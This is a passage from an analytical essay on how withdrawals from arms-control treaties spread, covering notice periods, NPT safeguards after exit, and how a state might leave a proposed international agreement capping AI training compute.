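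The periods are probably short because a government will not promise to wait a year if it thinks its survival might be at stake. The nuclear ban treaty fits this explanation, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined it and its members gave up little that they had. Habit probably matters too, since the NPT took most of its withdrawal clause from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which also required three months' notice.

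### What the other parties can do with the time

The remaining parties can use the notice period to persuade the departing state to stay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise them not to treat an announced exit as settled, and cite the United States' reversal of its planned withdrawal from the World Health Organization. The United States gave a year's notice in July 2020, so the withdrawal was still pending when Joe Biden became president in January 2021, and he revoked the notice on his first day.

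The American notice under the Open Skies Treaty was given two months earlier but ran for only six months, so it took effect in November 2020, before Biden took office. After that, the United States could return only by joining again, which is much harder than revoking a notice by letter. If the treaty had required twelve months' notice, Biden could have revoked it until late May 2021. His administration decided that month not to rejoin, so it might have let the notice run out anyway. Still, when a notice period outlasts the government that gave notice, the next government can easily stay in the treaty.

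A longer notice period doesn't always keep a state from leaving. According to Helfer, the International Labour Organization required two years' notice, but the United States still left when that period ended in 1977.

Governments also need time to agree on penalties. Threatening sanctions is most useful before the exit takes effect, because the departing state can still avoid them by revoking its notice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American research institute, the Open Skies Treaty requires a conference 30 to 60 days after a state gives notice, and the departing state attends. The parties met in July 2020 to discuss the American notice, but the United States still left.

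The NPT has no such rule, and its parties first met eighteen days after North Korea's three-month notice period had ended. An earlier meeting would probably not have produced penalties while China opposed them. Penalties seem to depend much less on the length of the notice period than on whether the main powers agree.

Inspectors can use the notice period to establish what the departing state has. The state must admit them until the last day, and if they finish an inventory by then, the other parties at least know what it had when it left. A three-month period is too short if a full inventory takes five months. Inspectors also need the state's cooperation, which North Korea refused in 1993 before it suspended its notice of withdrawal. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*'s draft AI treaty would require a departing state to spend twelve months helping inspectors certify that it cannot build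 dangerous systems.

Other parties can also use the notice period to prepare their own exits, so one withdrawal can lead to more. Before a rival gives notice, a defence ministry that wants the banned weapon can argue only that the rival might leave one day. Once there is a departure date, the ministry can ask for money, designs and a parliamentary vote in time for it. Japan gave Britain two years' warning of this kind before Britain laid down new battleships in 1937.

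But some preparations make leaving less necessary. A worried neighbour might use a six-month notice period to obtain a security guarantee or buy defences that the treaty allows. Studies of withdrawal have mostly counted exits and include little about what other governments did during that time, so it is hard to say which kind of preparation is more common.

### How far behind a follower ends up

In a simple model, a longer notice period does not protect the remaining parties from falling behind the state that leaves, because a state that follows must wait out its own notice period too.

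Let N be the notice period, and let d be the time the follower takes to decide after the first leaver gives notice. B1 and B2 are the breakout times of the first leaver and the follower. Neither state starts work on the banned weapon until it is free. The first leaver then has the weapon at time N + B1. The follower gives notice at time d, is free at d + N, and has the weapon at d + N + B2. It therefore trails by

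(d + N + B2) − (N + B1) = d + B2 − B1.

The length of the notice period doesn't change how far the follower trails the first leaver, because both states serve the same notice. For illustration, suppose the follower takes one month to decide, the first leaver needs two months to build the weapon and the follower needs four. The follower then trails by 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 months.

| Months after the first notice | 3-month notice | 12-month notice |
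|---|---|---|
| Follower gives notice | 1 | 1 |
| First leaver is free | 3 | 12 |
| Follower is free | 4 | 13 |
| First leaver has the weapon | 5 | 14 |
| Follower has the weapon | 8 | 17 |
| Gap between the two weapons | 3 | 3 |

The longer period delays both weapons by nine months but does not change the first leaver's advantage. It gives the other parties fourteen months' warning of the first weapon instead of five, which is valuable if they can use the time to bargain or defend themselves.

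The result depends on the follower deciding within a month. If it waits until the first leaver's exit takes effect before giving notice, then d equals N. The follower trails by 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 months under a three-month notice and by 12 + 4 − 2 = 14 months under a twelve-month notice. A long notice period therefore leaves a follower further behind if it waits for the outcome of the bargaining that the period is supposed to allow. This gives a frightened government one more reason to file a precautionary notice early. If several governments do so, the depositary will receive their notices within weeks.

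### Leaving on the same date

A treaty could avoid this by letting any other party leave on the same date as the first leaver, without a separate notice period. If the follower decides within the first leaver's notice period (d ≤ N), both states are free at time N. The gap is then B2 − B1, or 2 months in the example. The follower can use the whole notice period to decide without falling further behind.

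Under this rule, the length of the notice does matter to a government that decides slowly. If its parliament needs five months to decide, a three-month notice is too short. Even if the state may leave as soon as it decides, it is free of the treaty two months after the first leaver and trails by four months. With a twelve-month notice, it is ready in time and trails by two months.

The Washington Naval Treaty went further and released every party automatically. The other treaties in the table with more than two parties require each follower to give its own full notice. Letting followers leave on the same date as the first leaver would be less destructive than automatic termination, because states that want to stay would still be bound to one another. It would also reduce the need for precautionary notices, particularly if a follower's right to leave lapsed when the first leaver revoked its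 notice.

The drawback is that the option makes it easier to follow another party out of the treaty. A government that already wanted to leave could wait for someone else to give notice, then leave without a separate waiting period. In the threshold model, the option would reduce the loss from leaving for every remaining party at once. Whether it helps depends on how many parties would leave out of fear of falling behind and how many are only waiting for an excuse.

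### When states prepare, cheat or build at different speeds

In practice, states can do some weapons development before a treaty stops binding them. The INF Treaty banned the production and flight-testing of certain missiles but not research on them. The United States announced such research in December 2017, which helps explain how it could test a missile so soon after the treaty ended.

The length of the notice period can matter again when some of the preparation is lawful. In the example, suppose the follower needs ten months instead of four, and eight of those are for work the treaty allows, such as design and training. The first leaver did all its lawful preparation before giving notice and still needs two months after it leaves. Under a three-month notice, the follower can finish three months' work before the treaty stops binding it and has seven left, so it trails by 1 + 7 − 2 = 6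 months. Under a twelve-month notice, it can finish all eight months of lawful work and has two left, so it trails by only 1 month. Longer notice helps the state with more lawful work still to do, which will often be the follower, since the first leaver chose the date.

Cheating has the opposite effect. If the first leaver secretly starts the banned work on the day it gives notice, it has the weapon after two months, while still a party. In the original example, an honest follower that gives notice after one month has its own weapon in month 8 under a three-month notice period, 6 months behind, and in month 17 under a twelve-month period, 15 months behind. If inspectors catch the violation, the follower may be able to suspend its obligations for material breach and avoid most of that wait. Without good inspections, a long notice period mainly delays the states that comply with it.

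The follower may also build faster. If the first leaver needs six months and the follower two, the formula gives 1 + 2 − 6 = −3, so the follower gets the weapon three months earlier. A state in the first leaver's position has good reason not to leave, unless it has misjudged its rival or cares more about prestige than about getting the weapon first. The formula also covers only the first weapon. A state that leads by three months may fall far behind within a few years if its rival can build five times as many weapons.

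### Long notice or short

The case for long notice periods is that they take away the advantage of surprise. An opportunistic state wants to gain something before others can react, and each extra month gives the others more time. Peacock and colleagues found some evidence that governments value this protection. In their data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, states were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them.

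That finding may not carry over to weapons. Peacock and colleagues point out that signing an agreement with 24 months' notice instead of 12 adds little burden for a state. But a government that has to go without a weapon for another year while its neighbour arms may lose a war, which is far worse than losing some money by keeping an environmental rule for that long.

A state that feels threatened may break or suspend the treaty if lawful withdrawal takes too long. In another invented example, an opportunistic state would gain 5 by leaving without warning, and each month of notice lets the other states reduce that gain by 1, so five months' notice is enough to keep it in the treaty. A frightened state loses 1 for every month it stays bound and would lose 8 in sanctions and reputation if it cheated, so it will wait out any notice period shorter than eight months. A notice period of six or seven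 months therefore deters the opportunistic state without driving the frightened one to cheat.

If the danger is worse and the frightened state loses 2 a month, it will wait less than four months. No single notice period then works for both states, because any period short enough for the frightened state is too short to stop the opportunist. One way to address this is to let the first leaver's neighbours leave on the same date it does. They then get long notice without having to serve a second period of their own.

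In the table, longer notice is not associated with fewer exits. The four treaties with about three months' notice have had one exit, which is disputed, and the five with six months' notice have had nine. Five of those nine were from the landmine ban, and the treaty's subject and the location of the states that left explain those exits far better than its notice period does. The landmine ban also keeps a state at war bound until the fighting ends, which is the hardest rule to wait out, and Ukraine announced a suspension instead of withdrawing.

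Other suspensions are harder to attribute to the notice period. The United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty as soon as the six-month notice period began, and might have done the same if it had been three months. In 2007 Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from the conventional forces treaty with 150 days' notice, but it gave 150 days' notice of a suspension instead.

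## What happens to inspections after an exit

Once inspections of a departing state end, the remaining parties have to decide whether to stay in the treaty without knowing what that state is building.

In an invented example, a state would lose 10 by leaving a treaty and 4 by staying, plus 1 for each nuclear weapon that a former member acquires. A year after the exit, officials put the chance that the former member has no weapons at 70 per cent, the chance of four at 20 per cent and the chance of ten at 10 per cent. The expected number of weapons is 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8, so the expected loss from staying is 5.8 and the state should stay. But a defence ministry that plans for the worst case will assume ten weapons, which raises the loss from staying to 14, and will recommend leaving.

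If inspectors could still find out the true number of weapons, the state would leave only if there were ten, since its loss would be just 8 if there were four. Inspections would therefore reduce how often it leaves from every time, under worst-case planning, to one time in ten.

Estimates of a country's arsenal can vary widely once inspectors leave, as they have for North Korea. IAEA inspectors returned to its Yongbyon site in 2007 under a negotiated deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The agency has since relied largely on satellite images. By the mid-2020s, published estimates of the country's arsenal ran from about 50 warheads to more than 120.

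### Why safeguards end with membership

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their nuclear material but normally last only as long as the state remains in the treaty. Article 26 of North Korea's agreement sets this limit, and most other parties' agreements have the same clause because they follow a model text from the early 1970s.

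A withdrawal therefore ends both the promise not to build a bomb and the inspections that would show whether the state was building one. Unless another agreement forbids it, the state may then make weapons with reactors and plutonium that it acquired under inspection. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that a supplier whose customer leaves and builds a bomb might itself appear to have broken the treaty, because the NPT restricts nuclear exports to items under safeguards.

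Some governments argue that the duty to use this material peacefully survives withdrawal. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves legal situations that arose before a state withdrew, and the state obtained its reactor fuel on the understanding that the fuel would not be used in weapons. But Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, and the safeguards agreement states when it ends. The departing state would probably have the stronger argument, so governments have looked for a more explicit basis for the duty.

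### Safeguards attached to particular items

Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected particular items rather than whole countries. If one state sold another a reactor, the agency could agree to safeguard that reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produced. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this kind.

Since the 1970s, item-specific safeguards agreements have generally lasted as long as the items remain usable, whatever treaties the state joins or leaves. A state that accepts a comprehensive safeguards agreement normally suspends its older agreements, which take effect again if the comprehensive agreement lapses.

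North Korea had a 1977 item-specific agreement covering a Soviet-supplied research reactor. That agreement did not depend on NPT membership, so the IAEA still had a claim to inspect the reactor after 2003. But the claim was of little use, because North Korea would not let inspectors in and made its plutonium in a larger reactor that it had built itself.

### Automatic review by the Security Council

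Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that the UN Security Council should automatically hold a review whenever a state gives notice of withdrawal from the NPT. In 2004 the panel that warned the UN Secretary-General of a "cascade of proliferation" also asked for immediate verification of the departing state's compliance, under a Council mandate if necessary.

A duty to hold a review would have changed little in 2003, when the Council met and agreed on nothing. The Council can act only with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. A group of experts organized by Stanford and Princeton universities therefore wanted it to commit itself in advance. It would declare it a threat to the peace for a state to leave the NPT and make weapons with what it had acquired as a member, and would be ready to authorize increasingly severe measures.

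Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, made a narrower proposal in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006), covering only states the IAEA had already found in non-compliance. If such a state withdrew, its withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to the peace, and the state would have to give up the nuclear material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

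A general resolution is easier to adopt before any state has given notice of withdrawal, because no permanent member knows whether the next state to leave will be its friend. The Security Council has precedents for this. In 1992 its members' leaders called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2004 Resolution 1540 required all states to keep such weapons from terrorists.

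Under the Stanford and Princeton plan, the Council would still have to authorize each measure, so China could have blocked them, as it did in 2003. Under Goldschmidt's plan, the Council would order some measures in advance, and a veto could then only stop it from cancelling them. That makes his plan stronger, but gives permanent members more reason to reject it.

A review could also help the state that wants to leave. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, quote Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the treaty's negotiation. He thought the Council would be suited to "meeting security preoccupations of the withdrawing Party". Similarly, Bunn and Timerbaev report that the 1963 British and American draft of the Partial Test Ban Treaty would have let a state that wished to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.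 The final text left this out. If such a meeting persuaded a state to revoke its notice, its neighbours would have no exit to respond to.

### Safeguards that outlast membership

In 2004 Germany proposed that all the nuclear equipment, technology and know-how a state had obtained through NPT membership should stay under safeguards permanently. The European Union put forward a similar common position in 2005. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) contains a more recent version of the proposal. The paper is by the Vienna Group of Ten, which despite its name has eleven member governments, including Australia, Canada and Sweden.

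The Vienna Group's main recommendation covers material, equipment and technology that a state "acquired" for peaceful purposes, which might mean only imports. A background note adds what the state "developed" and mentions facilities. The wider version would matter much more for a country that enriches uranium in plants it built itself, as Iran does.

An agreed principle alone would not oblige a state to admit inspectors after it leaves. Goldschmidt suggested that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants should sign item-specific backup agreements while they are still parties to the NPT. A backup agreement would take effect only if the state left the treaty and its comprehensive safeguards agreement lapsed. Signing early is important because a state about to leave has no reason to sign. A state that expects to stay gives up little by signing, so a refusal would be a mild warning sign,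 although some governments would refuse on principle.

Suppliers can also write "fallback safeguards" into their contracts. These are alternative inspections, for instance by the supplier, that begin if the IAEA can no longer carry out its own. In 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their export rules, agreed that suppliers and buyers should arrange such measures.

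A legal duty to accept inspections after withdrawal cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but it affects how other governments can respond if the state refuses. If safeguards lapse lawfully, a state that turns inspectors away has broken no rule. If they continue, the refusal is a breach, and other governments can respond to it without having to prove that the state is building a bomb.

### Returning or shutting down supplied equipment

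In 2004 France proposed that a state leaving the NPT should lose the use of nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others while a member, and should return them to the suppliers. The United States made similar proposals in 2007, aimed at states that violate the treaty and then leave. The Vienna Group asks suppliers to include return or dismantling clauses in their contracts.

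Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that France's rule would have taken much from North Korea. North Korea began receiving Soviet help with its nuclear programme in the 1950s, long before it joined the NPT. The reactor that produced its plutonium was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came largely from its own mines.

Some items are also much easier to return than others. Fuel can be shipped in casks, but a large reactor that has run for years cannot, and engineers keep what they have learned. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

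Returning nuclear material to its supplier works best if it is routine and begins well before any exit. Russia, which fuels Iran's power station at Bushehr, agreed in 2005 to take the spent fuel back. If Iran left the NPT, Russia could also stop sending new fuel, and the reactor would eventually have to shut down. But no supplier has a right to Iran's enriched uranium, because Iran produced it in its own plants.

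### Liability for earlier breaches

France, Germany and a Carnegie Endowment report all proposed that a state should remain responsible after withdrawal for violations it committed as a party. This proposal has met the least resistance because it largely restates existing law. It removes one motive for leaving, since a state that inspectors have caught violating the treaty cannot end the case by withdrawing.

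Germany also proposed barring a state from withdrawing if it "is or is alleged to be" in non-compliance. Bunn and Rhinelander supported a ban on withdrawal by states in non-compliance, but the word "alleged" would let a rival keep a state in the treaty by accusing it. The Vienna Group's 2024 paper drops the idea and describes withdrawal as a right that parties may exercise under the conditions of Article X.

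### What governments adopted

The Security Council took up several of these proposals in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously on 24 September 2009 at a meeting chaired by President Barack Obama. In the resolution the Council:

- undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", including the reasons the state gives;
- affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left; and
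- encouraged suppliers to require a right to the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or the IAEA finds it in non-compliance.

The resolution does not declare any withdrawal a threat to the peace or keep safeguards in force. Its provision on returning equipment is only encouragement. The Council could fulfill its promise to address a withdrawal notice by holding a closed meeting and issuing nothing, which is what it did in April 2003. No state has given notice since 2009, so the promise has not been tested.

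The NPT's Review Conferences have achieved less. The 2005 conference, which Bunn and Rhinelander hoped would ask the Council to act, ended without agreement on substance. In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan, but none of its points dealt with withdrawal. The conference president noted, in a summary of the debate issued on his own responsibility, that the parties disagreed about how to interpret the right to leave.

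According to the United Nations, measures to address withdrawal were again among the topics expected at the 2026 conference. The parties also had a new edition of the Vienna Group of Ten's paper, *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2026). The conference adopted no final document, and therefore nothing on withdrawal. The next conference will be in 2031.

Disputes unrelated to withdrawal rules were the main cause of these failures. The Arms Control Association attributes the 2015 failure to a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 failure to Russia's objections to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Review Conferences work by consensus, so a dispute about one subject blocks agreement on every other. The proposals on withdrawal might have failed anyway, but the parties never rejected them on their merits.

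### The objections

The main objection is that new conditions would limit a sovereign right. Article X requires notice and reasons but does not mention inspections after withdrawal. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, therefore say the proposals are amendments presented as interpretations. Amending the NPT requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five recognized nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

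This objection is convincing against Germany's proposal to forbid some withdrawals, but much weaker against safeguards that continue after withdrawal. A state would still be free to leave and to build weapons with what it developed afterwards. It would only have to keep its promise about goods that others sold it because of that promise. Suppliers can also write this condition into a contract without changing the NPT, and a buyer that dislikes it can refuse to sign.

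Opponents also say, correctly, that the burden would fall only on states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer, so one that left the NPT would have almost nothing to return or keep under safeguards. Another one-sided duty is hard to accept for countries that already think these five have neglected their promise to disarm.

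Supporters can reply that non-nuclear states would also gain the most, since they have no nuclear weapons of their own to fall back on if a neighbour leaves. All eleven members of the Vienna Group are non-nuclear states, and three of them, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, have also joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But seven of the others belong to NATO and Australia is also an American ally, so critics can fairly say that most of the group relies on other countries' nuclear weapons. The supporters' reply answers the charge that the rules serve only the nuclear powers, but the rules would still be unequal. The proposals would probably win more support if the nuclear-weapon states accepted comparable inspections of their civilian plants.

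Stricter rules could also make governments accept fewer inspections or hide more of their work. The size of this effect depends on why a state might leave. A government that wants to protest, or to escape what it sees as biased treatment, loses little if inspectors keep watching its power reactors, but one that is keeping the option of a bomb loses a great deal and might build a secret plant instead. Safeguards meant to outlast a withdrawal therefore need inspectors who can find undeclared sites while the state is still a party.

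### Who may see the data

The states that stay in a treaty may also worry that the departing state will still get information about them. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, any party could get copies of photographs from any other party's flights. After the United States left in November 2020, Russia asked the remaining parties for written guarantees that they would not pass photographs of Russia to the United States. It also wanted them to promise that Russian aircraft could still fly over American bases in Europe.

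Western governments answered that the treaty already restricted the photographs to its parties, and did not give the new guarantees Russia wanted. Russia cited this when it announced it would leave.

Russia's concern was reasonable in principle. If allies passed their photographs to the United States, it would keep much of the treaty's benefit while Russia could no longer photograph American territory. Sharing of this kind encourages withdrawals because the first state loses less by leaving and its rival has less reason to stay. No guarantee could have removed the suspicion entirely, since governments can share files secretly.

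However, American satellites could already take sharper pictures than the cameras the treaty allowed, so Washington would have learned little new from the photographs. Russia may have cared more about unequal treatment than about secrets. It may also have wanted to make European governments choose publicly between a promise to Moscow and their ties with Washington.

The NPT mostly avoids this problem because the IAEA does the inspections and keeps the details confidential. Where states inspect one another, a treaty could specify that a party loses access on the day it leaves and that passing data to it afterwards is a material breach. These terms would not detect a secret leak, but the remaining parties would not have to negotiate new guarantees during a crisis.

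### Calming followers and deterring the first leaver

| Measure | Effect on a state thinking of leaving first | Effect on possible followers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Council review | Deters it only if it expects the Council to act | Calms them if the review brings the state back |
| Safeguards that outlast membership | Deters it if it wants its existing material for weapons | Calms them as long as inspectors get in |
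| Return or shutdown of supplies | Deters it if it depends on imports | Calms them by lengthening the leaver's breakout time |
| Continued liability | Deters it slightly | Has little effect |
| Ban on sharing data with a former party | Deters it slightly | Calms the leaver's rivals |
| Pledges not to withdraw | Has little effect | Calms them |

Bunn and Rhinelander raised the idea of the pledges in the last row in 2005. As many NPT parties as possible would voluntarily renounce their right to withdraw, at least until the next Review Conference. Such pledges would not stop a state determined to leave first, because it would not make one. But they could stop the exits that follow, as a slightly higher threshold for B did in the ten-state example.

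Safeguards that continue after a state leaves the treaty would do the most overall to keep others from leaving, because they make an exit less useful to a state that wants a bomb and let its neighbours know what it is doing instead of having to guess. Both effects depend on the state admitting inspectors. If it refuses, its neighbours will learn something from the refusal, but what they learn will alarm them.

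Returning supplies depends less on the state's cooperation, at least for fuel that has already left the country. It is also the easiest measure to adopt, since a supplier and a buyer can agree on it without the Security Council or a Review Conference. It is least effective against states that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium in their own plants, and these states could also build a bomb soonest after leaving.

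## How an exit could spread under an AI compute agreement

No international agreement limits the computing power, or compute, used to train AI. The United States and China, which lead the field, have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks these limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

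Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these commitments caps training, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

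A compute agreement would cap the computing power used to train AI and monitor the chips that supply it. Researchers have drafted such agreements in enough detail to work out roughly how an exit from one might spread.

### What an agreement might limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

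Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine the code and data. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that existed before the agreement.

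The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Developers have already trained models that exceed the training cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They call their thresholds guesses that need more study.

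### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each party would have 120 days to find its large clusters and bring them into declared facilities. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find these, governments would need sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and interviews with people who build data centres. These methods exist today, but they work badly if a government does not want its chips found.

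New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few companies make most of them, mainly in Taiwan. The draft agreement would require tracking each chip from the factory to its declared site.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one, as the draft allows. Ideally, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would report which they are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms good enough to resist a capable state that fears being caught, and they knew of no significant progress as of November 2025. They would give inspectors continuous physical access until such mechanisms exist.

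When a state left and sent the inspectors home, other parties would lose much of their information about its computing. Satellites could still show a data centre and some signs of its power use, but not reliably what its chips were computing.

### How fast a leaver could break out

A rough breakout time for a training run is

time = training operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization).

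An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format the draft uses as its standard. At 40 per cent utilization, meaning that a training run uses 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, 10,000 H100s do 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

A state that leaves might want a much larger run, such as one of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the cap. Such a run would take about five months on 100,000 chips.

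| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks |

The formula may understate the time needed because it leaves out failed runs and the preparation of data and code, and because utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. It may also overstate the time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ in two years rather than five, because they assume a faster, less precise number format and 50 per cent utilization.

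Construction takes longer than many of these runs. According to Finke, developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. Those times matter for a state building from nothing, but a state leaving the agreement would already have buildings, power and chips, because the draft lets it keep running old models on them. It could switch the chips to training, so its speed would probably depend on the chips it already had.

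Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to stop a breakout.

Better algorithms would shorten breakout time further. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued under the cap, the five-month run in the table would take about 48 days after one year, 16 after two and 5 after three. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as training. Research is harder to monitor than data centres, since a few people can do some of it with very little equipment. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the operations needed. By one estimate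 that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut them by a factor of 7.2.

### If one of the two leading powers leaves

If either the United States or China left, the other would have a strong reason to follow. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a gap this small, neither country could assume it would stay safe while the other trained without limits. In the threshold model, each has an exit threshold of one, but only when the state that leaves is its rival.

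A U.S. or Chinese exit would also weaken the agreement's institutions. Under the draft, the two countries are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and only council members pay its regular budget. Training runs between the two thresholds need approval from both countries' inspectors. The remaining members would have to replace much of the funding and rewrite the rules for approving training. UNIDO survived losing a quarter of its budget when the United States left, but its remaining members did not also have to worry about what the United States was building.

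Followers may have more time than this suggests if the two powers have unequal numbers of chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one has 100,000 chips, the other has 25,000, and both want a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The stronger power needs about 5 months and the weaker about 19. If the weaker power leaves first and both serve the same notice period, the stronger can spend almost 14 months bargaining before it gives notice and still finish at the same time. If the stronger power leaves first, the weaker finishes at least 14 months later, even if it follows at once.

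The weaker power therefore gains little by leaving openly, and has more to fear from its rival's exit. It may give notice of withdrawal as a precaution at the first sign of trouble, or hide chips while it is still a party. The stronger power can wait, but only if it trusts its count of the other side's chips. Hidden clusters or a better algorithm would leave it less time than it thinks.

China is probably the weaker of the two at present. In November 2026, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence and that China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to AsiaOne. He has an interest in showing that American export controls work. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China might hesitate to accept a cap that kept it behind, much as Japan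 resented its lower battleship limit.

### If a smaller party leaves

Most countries have few AI chips and no company close to the frontier. If another state left, they might be alarmed, but they could not catch up by leaving too. The draft reserves access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment above the permitted scale for parties, so they would lose that access if they left. Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. These benefits give a smaller party more to lose by leaving than most arms-control treaties do, as long as the main suppliers stay in.

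A smaller party's exit also gives the United States and China less reason to leave than an exit by either of them would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped advancing AI, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China could use that time to press the departing country to return, and both would have an interest in doing so.

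The exit of a country that hosts large data centres for foreign customers would be more serious. A company from one of the two leading powers could then rent 100,000 unmonitored chips there, and the other power might suspect that the host had left for this purpose. A small country's exit could therefore set off the rivalry between the two powers, even though neither feared that country itself.

Several parties could also leave because the same event affected them all. Finke gives a likely example of a fundamental change of circumstances, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. An algorithm that made large clusters unnecessary could have a similar effect, because every party would then doubt that counting chips still protected it. In either case, several parties might give notice of withdrawal within weeks of one another.

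### How this differs from nuclear arms

A nuclear programme gives other states more time to react, because a state that withdraws from the NPT with only power reactors must still separate plutonium or enrich uranium, and then build a weapon. With AI, the same equipment can do both permitted and banned work, so a state can switch from one to the other inside the same building.

The IAEA has a standard figure for how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much compute a dangerous AI model needs. A state that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations has broken the cap, but the model may only be similar to those already in use. Other parties would know roughly how soon the state could finish a given training run, but not whether the resulting model would be dangerous, and a cautious defence ministry would probably assume that it would be.

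Models are also far easier to copy than bombs. Developers have released many of the strongest existing models for anyone to download, and governments can't take those copies back. A state that left could start from one of them. The draft agreement caps further training of such models at 10²³ operations, which 10,000 chips reach in seven hours. If thieves took the leaver's new model, or its developers released it, other states could run it without training their own. The number of withdrawal notices would then be a poor guide to how far the technology had spread, and persuading the first leaver to return would not reverse that spread.

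A state could also profit from leaving a compute agreement, because its companies could then sell better AI at home and abroad. Those companies would press for an exit long before any rival gave notice. North Korea, by contrast, gained few sales from its bomb and lost a great deal of trade. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a sustained period. In the decision rule, that expectation raises the loss from staying for every party, even those with no enemies.

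Economic penalties might not offset that gain. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, since other parties could do little else to punish them. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A leader who expected AI to make the country much less dependent on trade would worry less about sanctions.

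### Why a rival might not follow

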